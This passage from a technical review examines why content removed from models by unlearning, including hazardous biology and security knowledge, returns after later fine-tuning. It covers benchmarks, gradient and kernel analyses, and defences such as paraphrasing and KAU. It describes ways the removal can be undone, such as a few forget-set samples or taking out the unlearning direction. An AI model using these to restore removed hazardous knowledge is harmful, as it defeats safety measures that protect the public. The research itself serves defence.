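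### Ranking later data by topic

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, seemed to confirm the natural guess that later data restores removed content when it covers the same topic. The benchmark sorts later data into three tiers. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the top tier describes Harry himself, the middle tier covers wizards and magic, and the bottom tier is Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text. Models recovered the most removed content after training on the top tier and the least after the bottom.

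In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that much of this ranking came from BLUR's procedure. BLUR trained each model for one epoch, but the tiers differ in size, so a larger tier gave the model more weight updates. Scores also rise and fall during training, so a single measurement can catch one tier at a high point and another at a low point. On the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, BLUR's measurement put the top tier ahead, but the middle tier had overtaken it after two steps.

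The researchers reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every tier, scored each model after every step, and kept its best score. Most of the top tier's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two tiers.

The rerun fixes the unequal training, but it measured how closely a model's answers matched the original model's wording without checking whether they were correct. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing gibberish. Once the model writes ordinary sentences again, its answers will share more words with the original's even if it gets every fact wrong. A model never trained on Harry Potter would show how much of the score comes from fluency alone, but retraining Llama 2 without the books was impractical.

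### The same people or the same question

Yoon and colleagues think the form of the later text matters more than its topic. They tested this on TOFU, where a retrained model is available. They took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned all 200 authors, removed ten, and then asked for each removed author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

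The researchers retrained the unlearned model on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the removed authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The second used the test's question, but for authors the model was meant to keep, such as asking for the full name of an author born in Copenhagen on a given date in 1944.

To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If that number is $d(s_1,s_2)$ and $|s|$ is the length of a string, then

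$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

"Paris" and "Parks" differ by one letter in five, so their similarity score is 0.8. The dataset with the same question form had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the test items, and the dataset about the same people averaged 0.2349. Two measures based on grammar ranked the two datasets in the same order.

One set of results, as the percentage of removed names that the model produced, looks like this.

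| Training steps | Unlearned model, same people | Unlearned model, same question form | Retrained model, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The retrained model never produced a name, so all of the recovery in the third column is leakage. The scores move in steps of 10%, which suggests the test had only ten questions, but a difference of seven or eight names out of ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

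Retraining on the same question form restored more names under all three removal methods that the researchers tried: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the removed authors restored no names even with long retraining, while the matching questions restored names after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods but was much easier to undo, and the matching questions restored every name.

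This is odd because the dataset that failed contains the removed names. Part of the explanation may be that its questions give a name and ask for a fact, whereas the test gives facts and asks for a name. Language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned in one direction, which would also explain why the retrained model scored zero after training on the names. The dataset that succeeded goes from facts to names, as the test does. But the comparison can't separate the effect of direction from that of wording, because it includes no questions that go from facts to names with different phrasing.

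### Content from the original training

Yoon and colleagues also tried removing content that Llama 2 had learned in its original training, which TOFU can't test. They used gradient ascent to remove Harry Potter trivia and tested the model on ten questions, such as when Harry's birthday is. Training on an essay about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the essay contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Training on similar trivia about other stories, including Frodo's birthday and Sherlock Holmes's magnifying glass, raised the score to about its original level and sometimes above it.

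Hu and colleagues had used the same essay to restore the text of the novel. Here it brought back hardly any trivia, which fits the idea that form matters. The scores above the original level call for caution, though, because the starting model was the plain version of Llama 2, without chat training, and practice at answering questions would probably improve its answers on any subject. A well-phrased generality can also score well on some test questions, such as the one about the ultimate message of the series.

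In a further experiment, the researchers took a biochemistry review from the hazardous-knowledge forget set and replaced key terms with random words, producing claims about caravans that contain a "basilican motif". After about 24 training steps on this nonsense, a model that had unlearned the review answered questions about it nearly as well as the original model. Nonsense in the format of the test questions helped less, so recovery seems to depend on resemblance to the unlearned text. But the altered review still had some connection to the topic because it kept some of its real vocabulary, including the abbreviation for the enzyme it was about, which the nonsense questions did not. The test also had only five questions.

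A result from Hu and colleagues is also evidence against an explanation based on form alone. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored 24.7% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Training on relevant English text raised this to 47.8%, and training on relevant German text raised it to 43.8%. German text shares few letter sequences with an English forget set, yet it raised the score almost as much. Wording and topic can probably both bring content back. Which matters more may depend on how uniform the forget set was, and TOFU's questions are unusually uniform.

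### What the matching questions repair

A gradient is the list of slopes that tells a training program how to change each weight. Let $g_R$ be the gradient from the later data and $g_T$ the gradient from the removed content. One small step of size $\eta$ on the later data changes the loss on the removed content, $L_T$, by approximately

$$L_T(\theta-\eta g_R)-L_T(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_T\cdot g_R).$$

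If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the later data also makes the removed content more likely. Yoon and colleagues measured the angle between them in the unlearned models. With all three removal methods, the gradient from the removed content was much closer to the gradient from the matching questions than to the gradient from the questions about the same people. The models' internal activations showed the same pattern.

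They then looked at which words the models had unlearned. A TOFU answer starts with a stock opening, such as "The full name of the author is", and then gives the name. Unlearning raised the loss much more on the opening than on the name. Since nearly every answer about names opens in a similar way, each example made the same few words less likely, and the model could meet the training objective by no longer producing the opening.

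In a direct test of this, the unlearned model was given the opening and completed it with the correct name in about 90% of cases, without any retraining. A developer can run this check at release with little computation. The result also explains why questions about strangers are enough to bring the name back, since they teach the model to start the sentence again, and it then completes the sentence with the name.

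Training a model to refuse was weaker still. Models trained to answer "I don't know", or trained with DPO to prefer a refusal, stopped giving the names sooner than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but the matching questions restored nearly all the names within a few steps.

The researchers also report that LoRA restored names faster than full fine-tuning, and suggest that this is because it trains fewer weights. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but it can't show whether the learning rate or the number of trainable weights made the difference.

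### Paraphrasing the forget set

If a model unlearns the stock phrasing because every example shares it, varying the phrasing should make the model unlearn the name instead. Yoon and colleagues call this syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways, discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or resembled one another too closely, and ran gradient ascent on the resulting set. The average similarity between the forget set's questions and the later data fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

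With the original forget set, the names came back quickly even after long unlearning. With the paraphrased set, none came back after 50 steps of unlearning. Supplying the opening of the answer produced 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after more steps. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

Paraphrasing the forget set also did less damage to the rest of the model. For the authors the model was meant to retain, the average of three quality measures was 0.31, compared with 0.16 using the original forget set. For real authors, it was 0.49 compared with 0.40. Scores on general facts were nearly the same. The better resistance therefore doesn't come from a more damaged model. Both versions still lost a lot: even with paraphrasing, the model gave correct answers about retained authors an average probability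 of only 0.06.

The later data in this test kept the old question form, which the new forget set no longer resembled, so the names might still return if later data resembled the paraphrases. The test with the opening supplied is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on the choice of later data. Paraphrasing is also easiest when the forget set consists of short questions. It is less clear how a developer would vary the wording of a novel when that wording is the content to be removed.

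### Does unrelated text bring content back?

If training on text unrelated to the removed content can restore it, almost any update is a risk. The published results appear to conflict. Doshi and Stickland found nearly complete recovery after training on unrelated data, and the Lorem Ipsum result is consistent with this. However, Hu and colleagues found almost no recovery after training on gibberish, and Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found none after training on Wikipedia articles.

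Dang and colleagues used two methods related to RMU. RAd adds a fixed direction to the model's activations for hazardous text, and RAb removes a direction. The direction can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness. The team then fine-tuned the unlearned models with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, related biology or security text, or Wikipedia. A small number of samples from the forget set or the related text fully restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not.

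| Experiment | Model | Removal method | Unrelated text | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | Gibberish | 1 epoch | Accuracy 24.7% → 25.1% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent, NPO | Lorem Ipsum | 30 steps | As much recovery as from text on Harry Potter |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | RAd, RAb | Wikipedia articles | 3 epochs on up to 1,000 samples | No recovery |

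The amount of training can't explain the disagreement, because the longest runs were on Wikipedia. Differences in scoring explain some of it. Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where greater fluency doesn't raise a model's score. The Lorem Ipsum result was scored by overlap with the original model's wording, which fluency can raise, so the two results may not conflict.

The choice of unrelated text matters too. Dang and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so unlearning had already trained the models to keep their original activations on that kind of text. More training on it would give the weights little reason to move. It is a fair model of a developer who mixes retained data into an update, but a user's recipes or legal contracts might have a different effect. (For the atypical airplanes, training on the retain set restored more than unseen pictures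 did, so the outcome evidently depends on the removal method as well.)

Some of the evidence that unrelated data restores removed content comes from retraining on other content the model had also unlearned. In Deeb and Roger's test, for instance, the model had unlearned both the retraining facts and the unrelated test facts. Dang and colleagues found similar recovery across subjects. They removed biology and computer security together, using RAd with a random direction, which left the biology score at 26.8%. Training on five security samples from the forget set raised it to 58.1%, close to the original 63.9%. With three other directions, the same training raised the biology score by less than 5 points. This kind of recovery comes from undoing a shared suppression, so it provides little evidence about the effect of training on text from outside the forget set.

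Doshi and Stickland's result for RMU still conflicts with the Wikipedia result for related methods. A direct comparison would apply RMU and a related method to separate copies of one model, then train each copy on several kinds of text found in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer should probably assume that unrelated text can restore removed content in some models, but that text resembling the forget set poses the greater risk.

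### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* and call it reversibility. Forgetting is reversible if the old behaviour can return without the model relearning the content, and irreversible if it can't. A developer wants the model to forget the forget set irreversibly and to forget nothing else. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because a collapsed model may also have forgotten the content irreversibly.

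One way to measure this is to compare the model after a later update with a retrained reference. Another is to look for the suppression inside the model and remove it. Dang and colleagues compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models, took the difference as the direction of the unlearning, and removed that direction from the unlearned model. In the four RAd versions, biology scores rose from 26–30% to 62–64%, and general knowledge stayed close to the original level.

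The method used no training on biology, and one direction could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. The knowledge must have been in the weights all along, so the forgetting was reversible. The method needs the original model, which a developer has but an outside user may not. It also works best when the removal acts through a single direction, as RAd does by design. If it fails to recover content removed another way, that content may still be in the model in a form that one direction doesn't capture.

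### Larger models, longer training and reinforcement learning

The studies by Hu, Yoon, Dang and their colleagues all used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Larger models know more about how facts connect, which gives a removed fact more ways to return, but they may also separate topics more cleanly, which could make precise removal easier. The starting model matters even within this size range. Hu and colleagues couldn't test whether hazardous knowledge returned in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, because common unlearning methods failed to remove it.

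The later updates were also short. Yoon and colleagues' TOFU runs covered about 750 question-and-answer pairs, counting repeats. The longest runs by Dang and colleagues processed at most about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer who continues a model's original training on fresh web text may use billions of tokens. That much training could finish undoing a removal that a short test only weakened. It could also overwrite any remaining content, since models gradually lose knowledge that their training data no longer covers. That much text would very likely mention the removed content somewhere, so the tester would need a reference model or a good control.

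All of these experiments train a model to imitate text. Developers also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. This could restore content that appears nowhere in the training data. Suppose an unlearned model still gives a removed fact in 5% of its answers. If it makes 16 independent attempts at a question, the chance that at least one is correct is

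$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%.$$

If an unlearned model still occasionally gives a removed answer, rewarding correct answers would strengthen whatever produced it. An ordinary update is unlikely to reward one particular removed fact, but broad training on science or coding questions might reward many facts close to it. A test would train the unlearned model and the reference model on the same rewards, leaving out every question about the removed content. It would also need to sample many answers to each question at release, because a model that gives the right answer once in twenty attempts can seem to have lost the content if the tester asks only once.

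## Finding out why the content returns

Unlearning changes some of a model's weights, and a later update changes many of the same weights again. If the new content and the removed content depend on the same combinations of weights, learning the new content can reverse part of the unlearning. Most explanations of benign relearning are versions of this idea, though they differ on what exactly the update reverses. A tester who can identify the cause in a particular model can better guess whether an untested update will bring the content back.

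### How much of an edit survives

Suppose unlearning moves a model's weights from $\theta_O$ to $\theta_O+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the edit. If the edit is small, it changes the model's output on a new example $i$ by about $\phi_i\cdot\delta$, where $\phi_i$ lists how strongly that output responds to each weight. Suppose also that the original model's outputs on the new examples were already right. Whatever the edit did to those outputs is then an error, and the later update tries to reduce it. The loss and its gradient are

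$$\tfrac12\sum_i(\phi_i\cdot\delta)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C\delta,\quad\text{with } C=\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

One training step of size $\eta$ turns $\delta$ into $\delta-\eta C\delta$. After $T$ steps, the part of the edit that remains is

$$(I-\eta C)^{T}\delta.$$

The matrix $C$ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies by a number $\lambda$. This number is the strength of the direction. It is large if moving the weights that way changes the outputs on the new data a lot, and zero if it doesn't change them at all. Each step multiplies the edit along that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the surviving fraction is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, provided that $\eta\lambda$ is at most 1. With 100 steps, this gives:

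| $\eta\lambda$ | Share of the edit that survives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0 | 100% |

The same update can therefore erase one part of an edit and leave another almost untouched. Fazel and colleagues apply this classical result about least squares to unlearning.

Whether the removed content returns depends on the directions in which unlearning moved the weights. For example, a fact's score might be the sum of two weights. Unlearning lowers each weight by 1, so the score falls by 2. Performance on the new data depends strongly on the first weight and not at all on the second, so training restores only the first weight and reverses half of the drop. If unlearning had instead lowered only the second weight, by 2, the score after unlearning would have been the same, but training on the new data would not have raised it.

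The fraction of an edit that survives depends on the edit's direction, not its size, which is one reason a large distance from the original weights can't prove that a removal will last. This is consistent with UCE's good record with names, since captions about other people may hardly use the directions that UCE edits. The derivation also assumes that the original model was right about the new data, which is closest to true when that data comes from the model's own training set. That may be why the atypical airplanes returned more strongly after training on the retain set than after training on unseen pictures.

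In a real network, the slopes change during training, and most updates use Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. So the filter is better for identifying which directions are at risk than for predicting a percentage.

### Knowledge graphs, where the cause is traceable

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Anna, born in, Leipzig). An embedding gives each entity and each relation a row of numbers and uses the three rows to score a triple. In TransE, one of three scoring methods that Fazel and colleagues tested, the score is

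$$d=\lVert e_{\text{head}}+w_{\text{relation}}-e_{\text{tail}}\rVert_1,$$

where the double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. A low score means that the model believes the fact.

Suppose, if we ignore a step that scales the rows, that Anna's row is (1, 1), "born in" is (2, 0) and Leipzig is (3, 1). Anna plus "born in" equals Leipzig, so the score is 0. The graph also contains the fact that Anna works for a bank, with "works for" at (0, 3) and the bank at (1, 4), which also scores 0. To remove the birthplace, an unlearning method moves Anna's row to (−1, 1). The birthplace now scores 2, but so does the employer, because both facts use Anna's row. Any later training on the employer, or on a new fact about Anna that fitted her old row, pulls the row back towards (1, 1). This makes the birthplace believable again, even though the later training didn't include it.

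Fazel and colleagues measured this on two public graphs, FB15k-237 with 14,541 entities and CoDEx-L with 77,951. They deleted a random 10% of the training facts and set aside about another 2% that no model had trained on. The later update mixed those unseen facts with retained ones and contained none of the deleted facts. They scored each model by having it rank the candidates for one end of a fact, then averaging 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a right answer in first place scores 1 and one in fourth place scores 0.25.

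The tests covered two existing methods. GraphDPO trains the model to prefer made-up alternatives to the deleted facts. ZeroFisher estimates how the deleted facts influenced nearby rows and tries to cancel that influence. On FB15k-237 with TransE, the original model scored 0.273 on the deleted facts, and the retrained reference scored 0.221. At release, GraphDPO scored 0.230 and ZeroFisher 0.225, so both looked close to ideal.

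The update undid much of this. On a sample of the deleted facts, GraphDPO's score rose by 0.079, while the reference's rose by 0.035 through inference alone. The remaining 0.044 is leakage, equal to about three quarters of the knowledge that retraining had removed. The table gives the leakage for each graph and scoring method, under whichever of 48 update settings was worst for the unlearning method. KAU is the researchers' own method.

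| Graph and scoring method | ZeroFisher | GraphDPO | KAU | KAU's reduction from GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 51% |
| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 46% |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 63% |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.108 | 0.052 | 0.021 | 59% |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.144 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 50% |
| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 82% |

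ZeroFisher's averages are less reliable than the others because some of its runs barely forgot anything and others overshot. The choice of retrained reference also adds uncertainty. With two other references, KAU's leakage on the first line was 0.025 and 0.016.

To find which weights caused the content to return, the researchers built hybrid models that took one group of rows from the updated model and everything else from the released one. Taking only the rows for entities that appear in deleted facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise. (A hybrid can exceed 100% because the groups interact.) Taking only the relation rows reproduced at most 5.4% of it in the unlearned models. The remaining entity rows also had almost no effect, but this was nearly certain in advance because no deleted fact's score depends on them. The comparison with the relation rows is more informative because every deleted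 fact's score depends on one of those rows.

The reference's rise came through the same entity rows, so the hybrids can't separate a return from inference.

Removed content returned even without retraining on old data. When the update contained only the facts that no model had seen, GraphDPO kept 68% of its leakage and ZeroFisher kept 79%. Doubling the length of the standard update changed the leakage very little.

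### Planning for the update

Fazel and colleagues' method, Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU), predicts how a later update will move the rows and chooses the edit accordingly. The developer doesn't know which facts users will add, so each unlearning step draws a random sample of likely ones. Some are retained facts about the affected entities. Others are stand-ins for future facts, made by combining an affected entity and one of its relations with a partner that the original model finds plausible. KAU then calculates how training on the sample would shift the affected rows:

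$$\Delta=-(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\Sigma)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}r.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ holds the slopes for one sampled fact, $r$ lists how far the edit has raised the facts' scores above their original values, and $\Sigma$ is a damping term that represents the limited length of the update. KAU scores each deleted fact at its current rows and at the shifted rows. A lower score means the model treats the fact as more likely to be true, so KAU takes the lower of the two and trains the rows to raise it to a target partway towards the score of a plausible false fact. A separate term keeps the retained facts near their original scores, so the update has less to correct.

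Penalising the predicted recovery directly would reward the method for undoing its own removal, because an unedited model has no removed content to recover.

KAU cut leakage by 46–63% on FB15k-237 and 50–82% on CoDEx-L, compared with the better existing method. With TransE on FB15k-237, the KAU model scored 0.284 on retained facts, slightly above the original model's 0.280, so collapse doesn't explain the lower leakage. GraphDPO's model scored 0.263. In a separate test that held the depth of forgetting roughly constant, switching off KAU's prediction of the pull on shared rows raised leakage from 0.011 to 0.025. This is good evidence that the pull brings the facts back, since predicting it would hardly help if something else were the cause.

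KAU's predictions are a rough guide to which facts are most at risk, but not to how much they will recover. In one run, the fifth of facts with the highest predicted recovery recovered most, by 0.459 score units on average, while the fifth with the lowest predicted recovery recovered by only 0.003. Across all 1,000 facts, though, the rank correlation between predicted and actual recovery was 0.21, and the average prediction was −0.009 when the actual average was +0.159.

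It also leaves a good deal of leakage, which on FB15k-237 with TransH still equals 72% of the knowledge that retraining removed. On CoDEx-L with TransE, KAU took 13 seconds and full retraining took four minutes, so a developer with a graph of this size could just retrain. The method might be more useful in a language model, but moving it there would be hard because the slopes for one sentence can involve billions of weights, whereas a triple's score depends on three rows.

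### A linear model of an image generator

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of concept resurgence in the September 2025 version of their paper. They replace the image generator with a single matrix $W$. A picture $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$ combine into a noisy picture, and the matrix tries to recover the noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal L_t=\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert^2.$$

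The setting $\alpha_t$ is near 1 when there is little noise. The removed concept is a set of directions $\mathcal C$, and multiplying by $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions. The paper treats the removal as perfect when $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$. The gradients from the new pictures span another set of directions, $\mathcal S$, and the overlap is

$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S}),$$

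where $\lambda_{\min}$ means the smallest eigenvalue. The paper then gives a lower bound on the gradient in the removed directions, and another on the resulting change in the weights:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla\mathcal L_t\rVert_F\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \lVert P_{\mathcal C}\Delta W\rVert_F\ge\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal C}_{\max}+1-\alpha_t}.$$

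Here $\lambda^{\mathcal C}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the new pictures in the removed directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the new gradients overlap even slightly with the removed concept.

The bounds don't support that conclusion, because $\gamma$ is zero if any direction in $\mathcal S$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal C$. Suppose the new pictures use two directions, one identical to the removed concept's and one perpendicular to it. Despite the obvious overlap, $\gamma=0$, and both bounds show only that a length is at least zero. This reading of $\gamma$ favors the bounds by considering only directions inside $\mathcal S$. If $\gamma$ is instead an eigenvalue of the full matrix, it is zero unless $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal C$ both fill the entire space.

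It is easy to compute the gradient exactly instead. The noise is independent of the picture and averages zero, so

$$\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=2\,\mathbb E[(Wx_t-\epsilon)x_t^{\top}]=2W\Sigma_t-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I,$$

with $\Sigma_t=\mathbb E[x_tx_t^{\top}]$. Multiplying by $P_{\mathcal C}$ and using $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$ leaves

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}.$$

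The gradient in the removed directions does not depend on the new pictures. It is the same whether they show other celebrities or lobsters, and whether or not they overlap with the concept. This is because training adds noise in every direction, including the removed ones. A matrix with $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$ never predicts noise in those directions, which is an error on any picture, so training corrects it.

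This raises the question of what a model that never had the concept would look like. Take a single removed direction, uncorrelated with the others, in which the training pictures have variance $v$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best value of $W$ in that direction:

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t v+1-\alpha_t}.$$

With $\alpha_t=0.5$, an original model trained on pictures with $v=1$ has a value of 0.71, while a retrained reference trained on pictures with $v=0$ has a value of 1.41. The supposedly perfect removal sets the value to 0, which is further from the reference than the original model was. If the later update contains nothing of the concept, training moves the value from 0 to the reference's 1.41, correcting an error that the unlearning introduced.

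The lemma behind the bound on the weight change supports only half of the printed value. It also covers only one training step of the best possible size, although the proposition presents the bound as applying to updates in general. As the bound correctly implies, the change can be large when the new pictures vary little in the removed directions, but in this model a large change of that kind brings the weights closer to the reference.

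The proposition still explains why an unnatural removal is unstable. If a method forces a model into a state that no ordinary training would produce, almost any further training will start to move it out. But the proposition doesn't explain why a particular actress's face comes back, because its linear model has no prompts and no second set of weights in which her face could stay hidden. It also assumes the same perfect removal every time, so it can't explain why removed cars returned almost completely with EraseDiff but stayed away with UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models, but their experiments don't depend on the theory.

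### Why narrow answers are easy to reverse

The filter above follows the weights, while the theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) follows a language model's outputs. It tracks the share of answers that meet some standard, such as being safe. For unlearning, the standard would be that the answer doesn't reveal the removed content.

At a given point in an answer, let $s$ be the probability that the finished answer stays clean. Let $a$ be the probabilities of the next word if it does and $b$ if it doesn't. The new data suggests next-word probabilities $p$, and the model currently gives $m$. Leaving out the sums over prompts and word positions, a training step changes the share of clean answers in proportion to

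$$s(1-s)\,(a-b)^{\top}K\,(p-m).$$

The kernel $K$ measures how much training on one piece of text changes the model's outputs on another. This is the shared-weights idea in terms of outputs.

Huang and colleagues split the expression in two. The part containing $p$, the driving force, comes from the new data, and the part containing $-m$, the rebound force, comes from the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where $K$ is the identity matrix, the pull away from clean answers is $s\sum_i a_i^2$. The sum is 1 if every clean answer opens with the same word and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely openings, which makes the pull ten times weaker. This might help explain why models that had learned to answer "I don't know" gave the removed TOFU names again so quickly. However, the two forces aren't really separate causes, because they cancel when the new data matches the model's current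 answers.

The factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 when half the answers are clean and about 0.01 when 99% are. Other things being equal, the removed content should return slowly at first and then faster, so a test with a very short update could miss it.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on safety training. They trained models on sets of safe answers that ranged from a fixed template to many styles, and then on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. Among equally safe models, those trained on the least varied safe answers lost their safety fastest, even when the later data was ordinary instructions. In another experiment, they trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until all of them behaved about like the original. When they trained on the first data again, the models with more initial training relearned the behaviour faster, which showed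 that the models' weights still differed even though their scores matched.

None of these experiments involved unlearning, and the researchers present them only as consistent with the theory, since they couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size. They say the theory applies to benign relearning after methods that change word probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, but not after RMU, which works on internal activations. It also covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, because it assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable, and the kernel doesn't do so during a model's original training. The theory therefore covers knowledge about TOFU's invented authors, but not about real people, and it excludes most hazardous knowledge.

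### Neurons that hide the answer

A removal can also fail because the edit added something to the model and took nothing away. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by measuring how each neuron affects the probability of the removed answer. If $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ the probability of the answer, its influence is

$$A=h\times\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

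A neuron with a positive value supports the answer, and one with a negative value works against it. True removal should weaken the positive influences. If unlearning only hides the answer, the positive influences can stay the same while negative ones grow.

The researchers removed facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2 3B with five common methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. With most of them, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. The researchers examined gradient difference layer by layer and found the added negative influence mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which words affect which others. The method seems to have cut the connection between a name and the facts about that person without deleting the facts.

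In a second check, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. They measured how often the right answer was more probable than a random wrong one. If the model had no information about the right answer, this should happen half the time. After gradient difference, it happened only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. The model must still have information about the right answer to be wrong that consistently.

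When Yang and colleagues retrained the models on 10% of the forget set, accuracy on other removed facts rose from zero to 68% with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that began to guess at random would score 33%. The gradient-ascent and RMU results are well above that level. But after training on 1,000 ordinary instructions, every Llama model scored 33% or less, which is no evidence that knowledge returned. Another model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reached 64% with gradient ascent after the same instructions, which is stronger evidence that it did.

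The best evidence that hiding causes the return comes from their own method, SSIUU, which is gradient difference plus a penalty on any growth in negative influence. Retraining on 10% of the forget set restored 48% of the tested facts after ordinary gradient difference and 15% after SSIUU. On TOFU, the benefit was smaller, with word overlap of 45% for gradient difference and 32% for SSIUU, and after retraining on ordinary instructions there was no difference. Suppressing neurons therefore account for some of the return but probably not all of it. The influence measure describes the effect of a tiny change in one activation, so it can also miss knowledge stored jointly across many neurons.

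### Telling the causes apart

The tests in the table separate the main possibilities.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The new data taught the content or made it easy to infer | Give the reference the same update | The reference's score rises about as much |
| The update repaired an overshoot | Compare the release score with the reference and with guessing | The unlearned model starts below them and stops rising when it reaches the reference |
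| The update reversed the edit in shared weights | Measure how far the update moved the weights back towards the original model | Taking out that movement makes the content disappear again |
| The edit only added suppression | Measure neuron influence and use the logit lens at release | Negative influence has grown, or intermediate layers avoid the right answer more often than chance |

For the third test, let $\theta_O$ be the original weights, $\theta_U$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_1$ the weights after the update. The share of the edit that the update reversed is

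$$\rho=\frac{(\theta_1-\theta_U)\cdot(\theta_O-\theta_U)}{\lVert\theta_O-\theta_U\rVert^2}.$$

The value of $\rho$ is 0 if the update moved at right angles to the edit and 1 if it undid the edit completely. The tester can then subtract $\rho(\theta_O-\theta_U)$ from the updated weights and score the model again. If the removed content disappears but the model keeps what it learned from the update, the reversal probably caused the content to return. Subtracting a random change of the same length is a useful control, because general damage to the model could also make the content disappear.

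A small $\rho$ doesn't rule out a reversal, because an update can undo the few directions that matter and leave the rest of a large edit in place. The share is therefore worth calculating separately for each layer. Fazel and colleagues' hybrids are a coarser version of the same test. A hybrid that restores the content is much better evidence than one that doesn't. Failure to restore it proves little because each layer in a deep network has adapted to the ones around it, so the hybrid may simply have stopped working.

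More than one cause can apply to the same model. If an edit only suppressed the content, an update may bring it back by reversing the edit, and both of the last two tests will then be positive. An overshoot can also hide content that is still in the weights, in which case the score rises past the reference's level.

A developer can start with the tests that take the least compute. The release comparisons and the logit lens need no further training, and the reversed share needs only three sets of weights that the developer should already have. Training the reference takes the most compute.

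The cause also suggests which updates to test next. If the content returned through a person's row in a knowledge graph, new facts about that person are the riskiest updates, and facts about unrelated people are much less risky. If a single mechanism suppresses the whole forget set, an update on any removed subject risks bringing back all the others.

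## Choosing a removal method that survives later training

The loss functions of ordinary removal methods measure only how a model behaves at release, so they don't favour a removal that lasts. Some newer methods simulate a later update while they edit the model. Others search for an edit that small weight changes can't easily undo, or discard the old weights. Pushing the weights away from the original, paraphrasing the forget set and Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning, all described earlier, have the same aim. Stronger protection usually takes more computing time or reduces general ability, and most of the tests used deliberate relearning, which ordinary users don't do.

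### Rehearsing the later update

A developer who expects further training can simulate it during unlearning. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for a few steps and measures how much removed content it has regained. It then changes the real model so that the next copy will regain less. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights that fine-tuning produces from $\theta$, the aim is

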